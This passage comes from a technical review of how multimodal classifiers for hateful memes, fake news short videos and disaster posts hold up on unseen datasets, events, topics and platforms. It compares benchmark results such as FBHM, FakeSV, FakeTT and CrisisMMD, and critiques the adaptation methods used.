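| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 |

Random answers would score about 49 on FBHM. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 58%, lower than the 67% it would have reached by calling every meme hateful. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on Hateful Memes improved its performance on that dataset but not on FBHM.

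The models often missed hate that was disguised in symbols or codes, or phrased as the opposite of what it meant. They also missed contempt expressed as sarcastic compassion. They wrongly flagged harmless memes with unusual lettering, which were the largest group of false alarms for Qwen3-VL and both GPT models. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the models could still read the name of a group in these memes but not the friendly words around it. The models also frequently flagged counterspeech, meaning memes that oppose hate but use some of its vocabulary. A platform that relied on such a model would remove posts defending the groups it meant to protect.

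Bhaskar and colleagues built FBHM from types of meme that current models were known to mishandle. They say the results prove that models rely on superficial patterns in the standard datasets, but hard examples lower scores whatever makes them hard, so the evidence falls short of proof. FBHM is useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot measure how often a model errs on ordinary posts, and it is entirely in English.

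A repair experiment gives a better idea of the cause. Like the ORBIT method for translated claims, it leaves the model's weights alone and adds a vector to the hidden states, this time at every layer:

$$h'_l = h_l + c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $v_l$ is the added vector, $\alpha_l$ is its learned strength and $c$ is an overall multiplier. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model gives the correct label and matches the output it gives after seeing 32 examples. Bhaskar and colleagues used 500 labelled memes, made from 50 originals that they kept out of the test. With the vectors, Qwen3-VL's score on FBHM rose from 46.0 to 72.8, and its score on Hateful Memes rose slightly, to 69.8. A standard light fine-tuning method, applied to the same memes, reached only 46.6 on FBHM.

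Since the model itself did not change, it probably already represented much of the necessary information but still misclassified memes. However, the training and test memes cover the same types, and several types are harmless by design, so the vectors may partly encode which label goes with each type.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Mei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) on Hateful Memes and tested it on five other English-language datasets. For comparison, they tested the model without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each target dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

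| Test dataset | What the label marks | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | Fine-tuned on the test dataset's own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrideMM | Hate in memes about the LGBTQ+ movement | 65.3 | 64.5 | 75.1 |
| MAMI | Misogyny | 58.5 | 61.9 | 72.4 |
| MultiOFF | Offensive memes about a US election | 63.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 |
| HarMeme | Harmful memes about COVID-19 | 64.1 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
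| Harm-P | Harmful memes about US politics | 55.5 | 54.7 | 85.9 |

Training on Hateful Memes helped little on other datasets, and on HarMeme the model scored 9 points lower than with no training. Compared with training on the dataset being tested, it scored about 11 points lower on PrideMM and MAMI, whose labels are close to the Hateful Memes definition, and about 31 points lower on the two datasets labeled for harm.

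Harm is a different standard from hatefulness. According to Sharma and Patil, HarMeme counts content as harmful if it causes or could cause harm to individuals, groups or society. Their own collection, which draws its harm examples partly from HarMeme, labels as harmful a meme of Donald Trump with his eyes edited to a blank white. That meme would probably not count as hateful under Kiela and colleagues' definition, because it attacks a politician rather than people who share a characteristic such as religion. GPT-4o (2024) seems to have had the same difficulty without any training on Hateful Memes. Its F1 on Harm-P was only 5.6 out of 100, so it recognised almost none of the harmful memes.

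A test by Sharma and Patil comes closer to isolating the effect of new content. They trained four classifiers to detect hate in PrideMM and tested them on Hateful Memes, where the label is nominally the same. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. The best classifier, MemePIVOT (2026), had an AUC of 84.1% on PrideMM but 62.9% on Hateful Memes, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.1%. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, most classifiers built on CLIP reached an AUC between 80% and 87% after training on Hateful Memes itself, so the dataset is not simply too hard for such systems.

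New subjects and target groups thus seem to lower accuracy by about 11 to 16 points, and a new definition may lower it by as much again. This split is rough, partly because two teams of annotators can apply the word "hateful" differently, so some of the drop between PrideMM and Hateful Memes may also be concept shift. Accuracy also had more room to drop on the harm datasets, because models trained on matching data were most accurate there.

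Mei and colleagues recovered much of the loss on HarMeme without retraining. Their system represents a new meme as an embedding $g_t$, finds the $K$ most similar memes in a labelled collection, and lets them vote:

$$\hat y = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar y_k\,\text{sim}(g_k, g_t)\right)$$

The vote $\bar y_k$ is 1 if neighbour $k$ is harmful and −1 if it is not, closer neighbours count for more, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A version of Qwen2-VL trained on Hateful Memes with the paper's own method classified 60% of HarMeme memes correctly when it answered in words. Using the votes of labelled HarMeme memes instead raised accuracy to 81.7%. The model evidently grouped the pandemic memes usefully but could not identify which groups counted as harmful. The neighbours supply both new content and the new definition of harmful, so this result does not show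 which mattered more.

The method would let a platform entering a new country use a collection of labelled memes supplied by local moderators, and Mei and colleagues propose separate collections for different cultural sensitivities. The method worked less well on Harm-P, where voting reached only 64.5%, compared with 91.6% for the same method trained on that dataset.

*SyRHM* (2026) retrieves related memes to support its reasoning. Its accuracy on HarMeme was 70.3% with examples from HarMeme's own training data, 68.9% with examples from Hateful Memes and 75.1% with examples from MultiOFF. The paper attributes the strong result with MultiOFF to its similar political subjects. For this system, examples on a related topic helped even when they were labelled under a different definition, though its accuracy stayed well below that of classifiers trained on HarMeme.

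Newer general models have not closed that gap. Sharma and Patil gave four of them a one-sentence version of HarMeme's definition of harm and asked them to classify its 354 test memes. Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) was right on 78.8%, GPT-5.5 (2026) on 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) on 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 (2026) on 61.8%. MemePIVOT, a much smaller classifier trained on HarMeme, reached 88.0%. Sharma and Patil take this as a reason to keep using specialised classifiers. But MemePIVOT had learned from thousands of labelled memes how HarMeme's annotators judged harm, while the general models were given only one broad sentence. Some of their errors may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as harmful, and testing them with the annotators' full guidelines would show how many.

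## Tests on short videos about unseen topics and events

Detectors of fake news videos face the same problem as meme classifiers, but they can use more kinds of evidence, so more can change at once in a new setting. A short video on TikTok, or its Chinese counterpart Douyin, combines moving pictures with speech, music, on-screen text and a title. A detector can use all of these, as well as how the maker edited them together and the viewers' comments and publisher profile that the platform adds.

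Fake news videos often contain no altered footage. In *CEVA*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a clip of a police drill by West Lake in China that someone reposted as the capture of a real criminal. Most of the clip fits that story, but a few less prominent frames count against it, showing barriers holding back onlookers and a camera very close to the action. When their detector also used those frames and written descriptions of them, its estimated probability that the video was fake rose from 0.39 to 0.84. The detector failed on a one-shot video of an explosion whose text named the wrong entity, estimating only a 0.27 probability that it was fake. Nothing in that video's images contradicts the text, as with the flood photograph and the wrong city.

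Real and fake videos also differ in how they are edited. In *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score how well the parts of a video fit together. The text in real videos fitted the pictures well and the sound moderately well, while in fake videos it fitted the sound very well and the pictures badly. Tian and colleagues think this is because fakers often take genuine footage and add their own subtitles and voice-over. *FakingRecipe* (2024) found that real and fake videos also differ in the colours and dynamics of their on-screen text. Such cues may be shortcut features that fail on another platform.

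### FakeSV and FakeTT

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022) built the first, *FakeSV*, from Chinese news videos with their comments and publisher profiles. The paper on the FakingRecipe detector introduced the second, FakeTT, a set of English TikTok videos about events covered by the fact-checking site Snopes. The figures below, except the numbers of events, are from *Enhancing Fake News Video Detection via LLM-Driven Creative Process Simulation* (2025).

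| | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Douyin and Kuaishou | TikTok |
| Period | October 2017 to February 2022 | May 2019 to March 2024 |
| Fake videos | 1,810 | 1,172 |
| Real videos | 1,814 | 819 |
| Average length | 40 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Events | 738 | 286 |

Researchers usually use a temporal split for FakeSV and FakeTT, as *FakeSV-VLM* (2025) notes. They train on the oldest 70% of videos by release date, validate on the next 15% and test on the newest 15%. The error rates that Tian and colleagues publish fit a FakeSV test set of 304 fake and 238 real videos, so always answering "fake" would be right 56% of the time. The FakeTT test set appears to have 99 fake and 200 real videos, so always answering "real" would be right 67% of the time. Most videos in the full FakeTT dataset are fake, so its mix of labels seems to change sharply over time.

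### Keeping whole events out of training

A temporal split doesn't guarantee that the test events are new. If a rumour circulates for years, some of its videos fall in the training period and others in the test period, and a detector may label the later ones false only because it was trained on earlier videos of the same story. An event split prevents this by putting all the videos about an event in the same set.

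In *T3SVFND*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two splits on FakeSV. For the event split, they divided the events into five groups, tested on each group after training on the other four, and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three models received instructions but no training on the task.

| Detector | Temporal split | Event split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
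| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 77.8 | 76.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 70.5 | 69.4 | −1.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B (2024) | 58.8 | 58.5 | −0.3 |
| HCFC-Hou (2019) | 74.9 | 68.9 | −6.0 |
| HCFC-Medina (2020) | 76.4 | 70.3 | −6.1 |
| TikTec (2021) | 74.0 | 73.3 | −0.7 |
| FANVM (2021) | 79.7 | 74.2 | −5.5 |
| SV-FEND (2022) | 81.2 | 78.5 | −2.7 |
| T3SVFND (2025) | 84.5 | 80.9 | −3.6 |

The untrained models serve as a control, because their scores should also have fallen if the event split simply contained harder videos. GPT-4 lost only 1 point, so FANVM's 5.5-point loss is probably mostly because its higher score had benefited from training on some of the test events. The evidence for SV-FEND is weaker, because a 3-point difference could easily be chance with only about 540 videos in the temporal test.

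GPT-4's steady score doesn't show that it can handle new events. FakeSV's newest videos date from February 2022, before GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff, so its training data may cover any of them. The model also received only the title and on-screen text. GPT-4o, which also received frames from the video, scored 7 points lower, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that large models still have trouble with complex visual material. But this comparison changes the model as well as the input. Instructions and model versions may also affect the scores, since Guo and colleagues report 67.4% for GPT-4 on what appears to be the same temporal test.

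Both splits are easier than real use in some respects. In the event split, a detector can train on videos that are newer than the ones it is tested on. A stricter test would use events that are both later and unseen. Several of the trained detectors, including Zhang and colleagues' own, also read comments, where viewers may say outright that a video is fake. These detectors would have few or no comments to use for a video posted minutes after an explosion.

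Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy on unseen events, 88.0% on FakeSV and 86.7% on FakeTT. However, the FakeSV scores they list for FANVM (79.5%) and FakingRecipe (84.7%) are the ones other papers give for the temporal split. They may therefore be comparing their own result on a harder test with older detectors' results on an easier one. If so, their detector's lead is larger than it looks, but how much accuracy it loses on new events is unknown because they give no temporal score for it.

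### Test-time training

Zhang and colleagues' system tries to adapt to new events without labels. Besides telling real from fake, it learns a second task whose answers come free with every video: filling in missing words. It works as follows:

1. During training, hide 15% of the words in each video's title and on-screen text. The network predicts them from the remaining words together with the sound or the frames. Training minimises $$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FND}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$ where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FND}}$ is the error in labelling videos real or fake, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is the error in predicting hidden words, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second task.
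2. When unlabelled videos about new events arrive, hide some of their words in the same way. Adjust the part of the network that combines text, sound and frames, and the part that predicts words, so that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ falls. Leave the final classifier unchanged.
3. Classify the new videos using the adjusted features.

Suppose a flood strikes a town that never appeared in training. The network fills in gaps in the captions and so learns which words, sounds and scenes go together in reports about that flood. The classifier then receives features that should be more familiar.

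The full system scored 80.9% on unseen events. It scored 77.6% when trained with word prediction but not adapted to the new videos, and 77.5% without any word prediction. Almost all of the 3.4-point gain therefore came from the adaptation. When the system predicted words from the text alone, without sound or frames, it scored 78.5%.

The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and colleagues examined the settings for $\alpha$ and the share of hidden words on one of the five test groups. The method also needs a collection of videos about the new events before it can adapt, and the first misleading videos may already have spread by then. Most importantly, predicting words teaches the network what people are saying about an event, which can include the rumour. This training addresses covariate shift but does not teach the network which claims are true.

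### Keeping whole topics out of training

Guo and colleagues held out topics instead of events. They used a language model, with manual checks, to sort both datasets into nine topics. For FakeTT, they then combined three small topics. In each leave-one-domain-out test, a detector trained on all the topics but one and classified videos about the remaining one. MDFEND (2021) was built for posts with text and images, FakingRecipe (2024) for short videos, and DOCTOR (2025) is Guo and colleagues' own system. The table gives accuracy in percent.

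| Topic kept out | MDFEND, FakeSV | FakingRecipe, FakeSV | DOCTOR, FakeSV | FakingRecipe, FakeTT | DOCTOR, FakeTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 51.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Politics | 55.3 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Disaster | 61.4 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| Health | 69.9 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 85.3 |
| Culture | 78.4 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 88.3 |
| Science | 79.7 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
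| Education | 71.3 | 73.3 | 78.2 | – | – |
| Finance | 59.3 | 73.1 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Military | 66.7 | 87.3 | 93.7 | – | – |
| Education, finance and military | – | – | – | 77.8 | 86.1 |

FakingRecipe's accuracy on FakeSV ranges from 65.1% on politics to 87.3% on military news. Political videos may be harder to judge, so this gap doesn't establish that training on other topics transfers better to military news than to politics. If FakingRecipe would score 66% on politics after training on political videos, then leaving them out lowered its accuracy by only about 1 point, but if it would score 85%, the drop was about 20 points. Guo and colleagues do not report that score for any topic.

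In their table of "general" results on FakeSV, FakingRecipe scores 82.8% and DOCTOR 84.9%, which are 4.5 and 1.6 points above the models' averages over the nine topics, 78.4% and 83.3%. These differences do not isolate the effect of an unseen topic, because the general table almost certainly uses the temporal split, which tests only the newest videos, while the topic tests cover videos from every period. The table's accuracies for HCFC-Hou and HCFC-Medina, 74.91% and 76.38%, equal Zhang and colleagues' temporal results to the second decimal place, and Tian and colleagues give the same figures in a paper that states a chronological split.

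DOCTOR has two modules. The first is meant to stop the network from relying on whichever of sound and pictures is easier to learn from, since in some topics the falsehood may lie only in the other. It converts both into vectors of the same length, $x_a$ for audio and $x_v$ for video, and mixes them in a random proportion $\theta$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \theta\,x_a + (1-\theta)\,x_v$$

A second copy of the network, whose weights are an average over earlier training steps, computes its own mixture of the audio and video vectors as a stable target. Training pulls the audio vector towards this target when the mixture is mostly audio, and pulls the video vector towards it otherwise. Each vector also has its own classifier, so it has to be useful without the other.

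The second module tries to remove details that belong to one domain, such as logos. It summarises a video as four sets of features, which describe its emotion, its meaning, the layout of its frames and its timing. It then adds random noise to each in steps. After $k$ steps, a feature that started as $x_0$ has become

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ shrinks from 1 towards 0, so less and less of the original remains. A network then learns to reverse the steps, using all four original sets as a guide. Guo and colleagues expect this to restore what the different parts of the video have in common and to leave out incidental detail.

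Removing the first module lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points on FakeSV and 2.0 on FakeTT. Removing the second lowered it by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Both modules seem to help a little, but it is less clear that they do so by removing shortcuts, because noise blurs logos and factual claims alike. If logos mark real videos in all the training topics, restoring them would still help the network classify the training videos. Guo and colleagues did not test whether DOCTOR relies less on logos than other detectors do.

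Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RASR*, report slightly higher scores than DOCTOR's in the same kind of test. Their system finds eight similar videos with known labels, has language models write short reports on the frames, text and sound, and combines the reports with the video's own features. Its average over the topics is 84.2% on FakeSV, compared with DOCTOR's 83.3%, and 81.0% on FakeTT, compared with 80.1%. But the system is designed to take four of the eight similar videos from the same topic as the video being judged. When it was tested on a supposedly unseen topic, such as politics, it either had no videos to retrieve from that topic or retrieved labelled ones, in which case the topic was not unseen. Li, Ding and colleagues do not explain which happened, and a lead of less than 1 point is too small to rely on while this is unclear.

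By Li and colleagues' counts, real videos make up 67% of FakeSV and 75% of FakeTT in Guo and colleagues' version of the data. The FakeSV figure is apparently this high because that version treats debunking videos as real, and the FakeTT figure conflicts with the counts in other papers. If these figures are right, DOCTOR's average of 80.1% on FakeTT is only about 5 points better than always answering "real". Neither paper gives the mix of labels in each topic or any macro-F1 scores for these tests, so even the 93.7% on military news could partly reflect a topic with few fakes.

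### Training on one platform and testing on another

A harder test is to train a detector on one dataset and run it on another, because the platform, the subjects and usually the language change. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (Lang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors this way on FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC (English YouTube videos from 2016 to 2018). *Self-Reflective Multi-modal Reasoning for Short-Video Fake News Detection* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding scores for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset, and adds its own system, SRM-FND. The table shows accuracy in percent.

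| Detector | FakeSV, after training on FakeSV | FakeSV, after training on FakeTT | FakeTT, after training on FakeTT | FakeTT, after training on FakeSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANVM (2021) | 79.9 | 51.4 | 71.9 | 57.5 |
| SV-FEND (2022) | 80.8 | 53.5 | 77.3 | 63.0 |
| FakingRecipe (2024) | 84.7 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| ExMRD (2025) | 86.9 | 50.5 | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| SRM-FND with InternVL3.5 8B (2025) | 90.0 | 64.9 | 91.3 | 70.2 |
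| SRM-FND with Qwen3-VL 8B (2025) | 91.3 | 76.2 | 92.3 | 72.2 |

The older detectors' transfer scores, reported by Lang and colleagues, are consistent with testing on the whole of the other dataset. Giving the same answer for every video would then be right on 50% of FakeSV and 59% of FakeTT, so several of these detectors had learned almost nothing that carried over. ExMRD was the best of the four on familiar data but the worst on FakeSV after training on FakeTT, so a high score on familiar data is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector will transfer.

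Language is not the main reason the detectors do poorly on a new dataset. FakeTT and FVC are both in English, yet the five detectors scored between 55% and 61% when moved from FakeTT to FVC, and between 48% and 62% in the other direction, no better than in transfers between Chinese and English. The two English datasets differ in platform, years, events and how researchers collected the videos, and the tests do not separate the effects of these differences.

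SRM-FND does better, though it still loses 15 to 20 points with Qwen3-VL. Xu and colleagues have GPT-5.1 (2025) generate a verdict and reasons for each training video without access to the label. GPT-5.1 then generates reasons for the opposite verdict and discards any that appear on both sides. They keep the remaining reasons for the correct label and train a small VLM to produce the verdict followed by those reasons. They also translate the training texts between Chinese and English so that the model doesn't depend on one language.

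They report the results by topic, which provides the comparison missing from Guo and colleagues' tests. Each row below shows results on the same test videos before and after the training data changed. The model is SRM-FND with Qwen3-VL.

| Topic | FakeSV, after training on FakeSV | FakeSV, after training on FakeTT | FakeTT, after training on FakeTT | FakeTT, after training on FakeSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
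| Hard news | 92.9 | 83.9 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Life and trivia | 88.7 | 74.2 | 93.3 | 80.0 |
| Social safety | 92.4 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 53.8 |
| Specialised knowledge | 92.3 | 62.5 | 92.9 | 48.2 |

After training on the same dataset, the model gets 92% to 93% of videos about specialised knowledge right, so the low scores in the other columns are failures of transfer rather than a sign that these videos are hard. The score on social safety in FakeTT falls about as sharply, but the test includes only 26 such videos, so the fall amounts to ten more errors.

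Without any training on the task, GPT-5.1 scored 65.9% on FakeSV and 70.2% on FakeTT. SRM-FND beat it on FakeTT by 22 points after training on FakeTT, but by only 2 after training on FakeSV. A platform with no labelled videos of its own might therefore gain little from a detector trained elsewhere. GPT-5.1 is a 2025 model and could not search the web in this comparison, and none of these papers tested the frontier models of late 2026.

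### Adapting as events arrive

Lang and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost accuracy without labels. Many adaptation methods assume that confident predictions tend to be right, and adjust the network to make its predictions on new data more confident. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. With two labels, $H$ is 0.69 when the network is completely undecided and 0.20 when it gives one label a probability of 0.95.

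News creates a problem for this approach because videos about one event usually share a label. In 85.5% of FakeSV's events, one label outnumbers the other by more than four to one. If every video in a batch concerns the same hoax, the network can lower the entropy most easily by labeling them all fake, and it may carry that bias over to the next event.

Lang and colleagues' system, RADAR, checks each new video against the most similar recent videos, which it keeps in memory. It discards those with high entropy and moves the new video's features towards those of the remaining neighbours. It then retrains on a provisional label that combines the predictions for the new video and these neighbours. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six possible transfers between the three datasets.

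| Method | Videos in random order | Videos grouped by event |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Tent (2020) | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| SAR (2023) | 62.7 | 53.3 |
| READ (2024) | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| SuMi (2025) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| RADAR (2026) | 65.8 | 64.1 |

Always choosing each dataset's most common label would give an average accuracy of 56%. Tent and SAR improved accuracy slightly when the videos came in random order, but grouping the videos by event lowered their accuracy to near or below that baseline. In the transfer from FakeSV to FVC, SAR's accuracy fell from 61% to 41%. A developer who tested only in random order would have chosen a method that makes the detector worse in use. According to the paper's text, SAR eases the problem and READ fails, but the paper's figures show the opposite.

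RADAR gains 3.6 points in the more realistic order, though 64% is still far below what detectors achieve on familiar data. RADAR also uses neighbours, so if the network confidently mislabels the first few videos of a new hoax, those labels can spread to later videos about the same event, repeating the silent failure across the event.

### Training hateful-video detectors on memes

Hateful videos are scarce in research datasets and slow to label, so *Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos* (2025) tests whether memes can replace them in training. Memes and videos are very different formats, but both contain pictures and words. The study uses two video datasets. HateMM has 1,083 videos from the site BitChute and uses the same definition of hate as Kiela and colleagues' Hateful Memes dataset. MultiHateClip has 1,000 English YouTube videos. The researchers merged its "hateful" and "offensive"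 labels into a broader "offensive" class, which includes anything likely to cause discomfort or distress.

Because of that difference in definitions, the researchers had to relabel the memes, which came from Hateful Memes and from MAMI, a dataset labelled for misogyny. Llama 3.2 11B (2024) first labelled each meme after being shown labelled examples from the video collection. Where its label differed from the original, a person chose between them using the videos' definition. Under MultiHateClip's definition, 42% of the Hateful Memes images had to be decided this way. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 memes and tested it on videos.

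| Training material | Macro-F1 on MultiHateClip | Macro-F1 on HateMM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Videos from the same collection | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hateful Memes, original labels | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Hateful Memes, new labels | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MAMI, original labels | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| MAMI, new labels | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Videos and relabelled Hateful Memes | 0.81 | 0.82 |

With their original labels, the Hateful Memes images did not help on MultiHateClip, and the misogyny memes lowered scores considerably. Relabelling the images raised the scores by 0.07 and 0.16 respectively. On HateMM, where the definitions already matched, relabelling Hateful Memes added only 0.01. The main obstacle was thus concept shift, the difference in definitions between datasets, and the change from memes to videos seems to have mattered little. The researchers estimate that relabelling 3,000 memes takes 10.5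 hours, compared with 53 hours to label 800 videos.

Small differences in the table, such as the memes' lead of 0.02 over real videos on MultiHateClip, could be luck. That test has about 200 videos, and the researchers reported whichever round of training did best on them. The test also makes videos unusually similar to memes, because Llama saw only one randomly chosen frame and the words, without music, tone of voice or editing. A second model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B (2024), saw 16 frames, and relabelling Hateful Memes similarly raised its MultiHateClip score from 0.70 to 0.79. It had no sound either, so neither result shows whether training on memes would help with a video whose hostility lies in how someone speaks.

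## Tests on disasters and news events absent from training

Short-video detectors lost 1 to 6 points of accuracy when researchers kept whole events out of training. Such tests combine two difficulties. A new event may look or read differently from past ones, as storm damage does to a classifier trained only on earthquakes. It may also involve facts that did not exist when training ended, such as whether a bridge collapsed last night. More varied training data can reduce the first difficulty, but the model needs an outside source for the missing facts.

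### Disaster types kept out of training

Disaster posts are a good test of unfamiliar appearance, because a reader can usually tell from the post alone whether it concerns a damaged road or a rescue. The standard collection is Alam and colleagues' CrisisMMD, which contains tweets from seven disasters in 2017: Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, two earthquakes, the California wildfires and the Sri Lanka floods. Ma and colleagues grouped the disasters into four types, trained classifiers on three types at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table gives accuracy in percent on the humanitarian task, which is to identify the kind of information in a post.

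| Classifier | Encoders | Earthquakes | Hurricanes | Wildfires | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fusion classifier | VGG (2014) and BERT (2018) | 72.6 | 65.5 | 69.7 | 93.5 |
| SCBD (2020) | DenseNet and BERT | 72.5 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 90.6 |
| CLMC (2024) | CLIP | 75.1 | 86.1 | 75.2 | 92.9 |
| SimMMDG (2023) | CLIP | 72.7 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| CMRF (2024) | CLIP | 70.0 | 65.8 | 78.9 | 93.1 |

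CLMC did unusually well on hurricanes, scoring 86.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute its advantage over the two older designs to CLIP's stronger pretraining, but they also gave CLIP encoders to SimMMDG and CMRF, which did no better on hurricanes than VGG and BERT. Something else about CLMC must have helped, perhaps how it was trained on the disaster posts.

The gap between floods and hurricanes is also weaker evidence of a difference between the disasters than it seems, because the two tests remove different amounts of training data. The three hurricanes supply about three quarters of CrisisMMD's tweets, so holding them out removes most of the training data as well as a type of disaster. Training on an equally small random sample would have separated the two effects. The flood test holds out a single event and removes very little. Floods also aren't really new to a classifier trained on hurricanes.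 *Differential Attention for Multimodal Crisis Event Analysis* (Munia, Nasraoui and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Hurricane Harvey post that shows a flooded street in Houston.

On a second dataset, DMD (2018), the choice of encoder made a clearer difference. Ma and colleagues used it to test whether classifiers could tell if a post showed damage, with one kind of damage left out of training at a time. When they left out harm to people, the basic classifier was right on 51.0% of the posts and SCBD on 45.1%, while the three rivals with CLIP encoders reached 86.5% to 93.4%. The undamaged examples changed too, because each kind of damage had its own set of harmless pictures, such as food or cars. The classifiers with older encoders were therefore tested on two unfamiliar kinds of picture at once.

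### Training a classifier to ignore the type of disaster

Ma and colleagues' own system, CAMO, tries to remove whatever identifies the disaster from the features that the classifier uses. The approach goes back to EANN (2018), a fake-news detector for posts with text and images, which trained its features so that a second network could not tell which event a post was about. CAMO does the same with disaster types. It splits the features of a post into a part $x_c$, which should determine the label, and a part $x_s$, which should absorb details such as scenery and writing style. Training then alternates between two steps:

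1. Train a discriminator $f_\phi$ to guess the disaster type $D$ from $x_c$, by minimising $$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = \text{CE}(f_\phi(x_c), D)$$ CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct answer.
2. Freeze the discriminator. Adjust the rest of the network so that the classifier $f_\theta$ predicts the label $y$ well and the discriminator does badly, which amounts to minimising $$\text{CE}(f_\theta(x_c), y) - \gamma\,\text{CE}(f_\phi(x_c), D)$$ Here $\gamma$ sets how much weight the network gives to hiding the disaster type.

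Suppose the three training types are equally common. If the discriminator gives the correct type a probability of 0.98, its cross-entropy is 0.02. If $x_c$ contains no information about the disaster type, the discriminator can do no better than give each type a probability of 1/3, and its cross-entropy rises to 1.10. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the network from the first case towards the second.

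CAMO also pulls the features of images and texts that share a label closer together, and trains on blends of two posts from the same type of disaster. When Ma and colleagues removed one component at a time, they found that these additions contributed most to accuracy on new disasters, so the adversarial step is probably not the main reason for CAMO's results.

On the simpler task of telling informative posts from uninformative ones, CAMO averaged 90.3% over the four unseen types, compared with 84.4% for the basic classifier and 89.1% for CMRF. On DMD, it averaged 91.9%, compared with 91.1% for CLMC. CAMO's lead over the strongest rival is about 1 point on each of these tasks, although Ma and colleagues describe the improvement as 4% to 21%. Three of the rivals beat CAMO on earthquakes.

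The causal graph behind CAMO also conflicts with the data. In the graph, only $x_c$ determines the label, and $x_c$ has the same distribution in every type of disaster, so each label should be equally common in all of them. But uninformative tweets were about twice as common for the Sri Lanka floods as for most other disasters. Features that contained no information about the disaster could not reflect this difference. By the argument of Zhao and colleagues, the classifier would then have to make extra errors somewhere.

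### Old data and rare classes

These results come from 2017 posts, and CLIP was trained on web images collected later, so its training data may already include scenes from the "unseen" disasters. The posts also predate modern image generators. In *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fact-checked claims with images and videos, AI-generated media appeared in more than a quarter of claims by the end of 2025.

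Ma and colleagues report only accuracy, which can be high even when a classifier fails on rare classes. Munia and colleagues tested classifiers on posts from the same disasters as the training posts. On the humanitarian task, their most accurate classifier reached 94.0% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 71. Adding a second attention step to an older design raised accuracy from 91.3% to 91.6% but lowered macro-F1 from 66 to 57. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the step, even though it made the classifier worse at some rare classes.

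Together, the two papers suggest that a CLIP-based classifier loses about 10 points on a new type of disaster, from 94% on familiar disasters to CLMC's average of 82%. The figure is rough because Munia and colleagues merged the categories into five, while Ma and colleagues describe the task as having eight.

CAMO's evaluation doesn't include confidence either, so it doesn't show whether a relief organisation could have spotted the errors on hurricanes from the classifier's scores. *Cross-disaster Domain Adaptation Using Co-training Variants* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does examine calibration across disasters. It tests variants of co-training, in which two classifiers provisionally label posts for each other. With only a few labelled posts, these variants consistently beat adaptation without labels, but the best way to use the provisional labels differed between types of disaster.

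Other recent work also favours adapting to each new disaster. AlNaimi, Al-Homaid and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid disaster damage assessment using deep adversarial sliced Wasserstein domain adaptation*, write that models trained on past disasters rarely perform acceptably on a new one, and propose using unlabelled data from the new disaster. Removing event-specific cues in advance seems to help less. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, which uses a causal method to do this, reports gains of up to 1.9% in F1.

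### Comparing events, topics, periods and publishers

CrisisMMD can't show whether a new event is harder for a classifier than a new source or a new year. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) compared these shifts using news articles without pictures. Its benchmark, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, released between 2017 and 2022. Each article is labelled reliable or unreliable based on a rating of its publisher.

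They fine-tuned a text classifier, DeBERTa-v3 (2021), and measured it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and correct labels:

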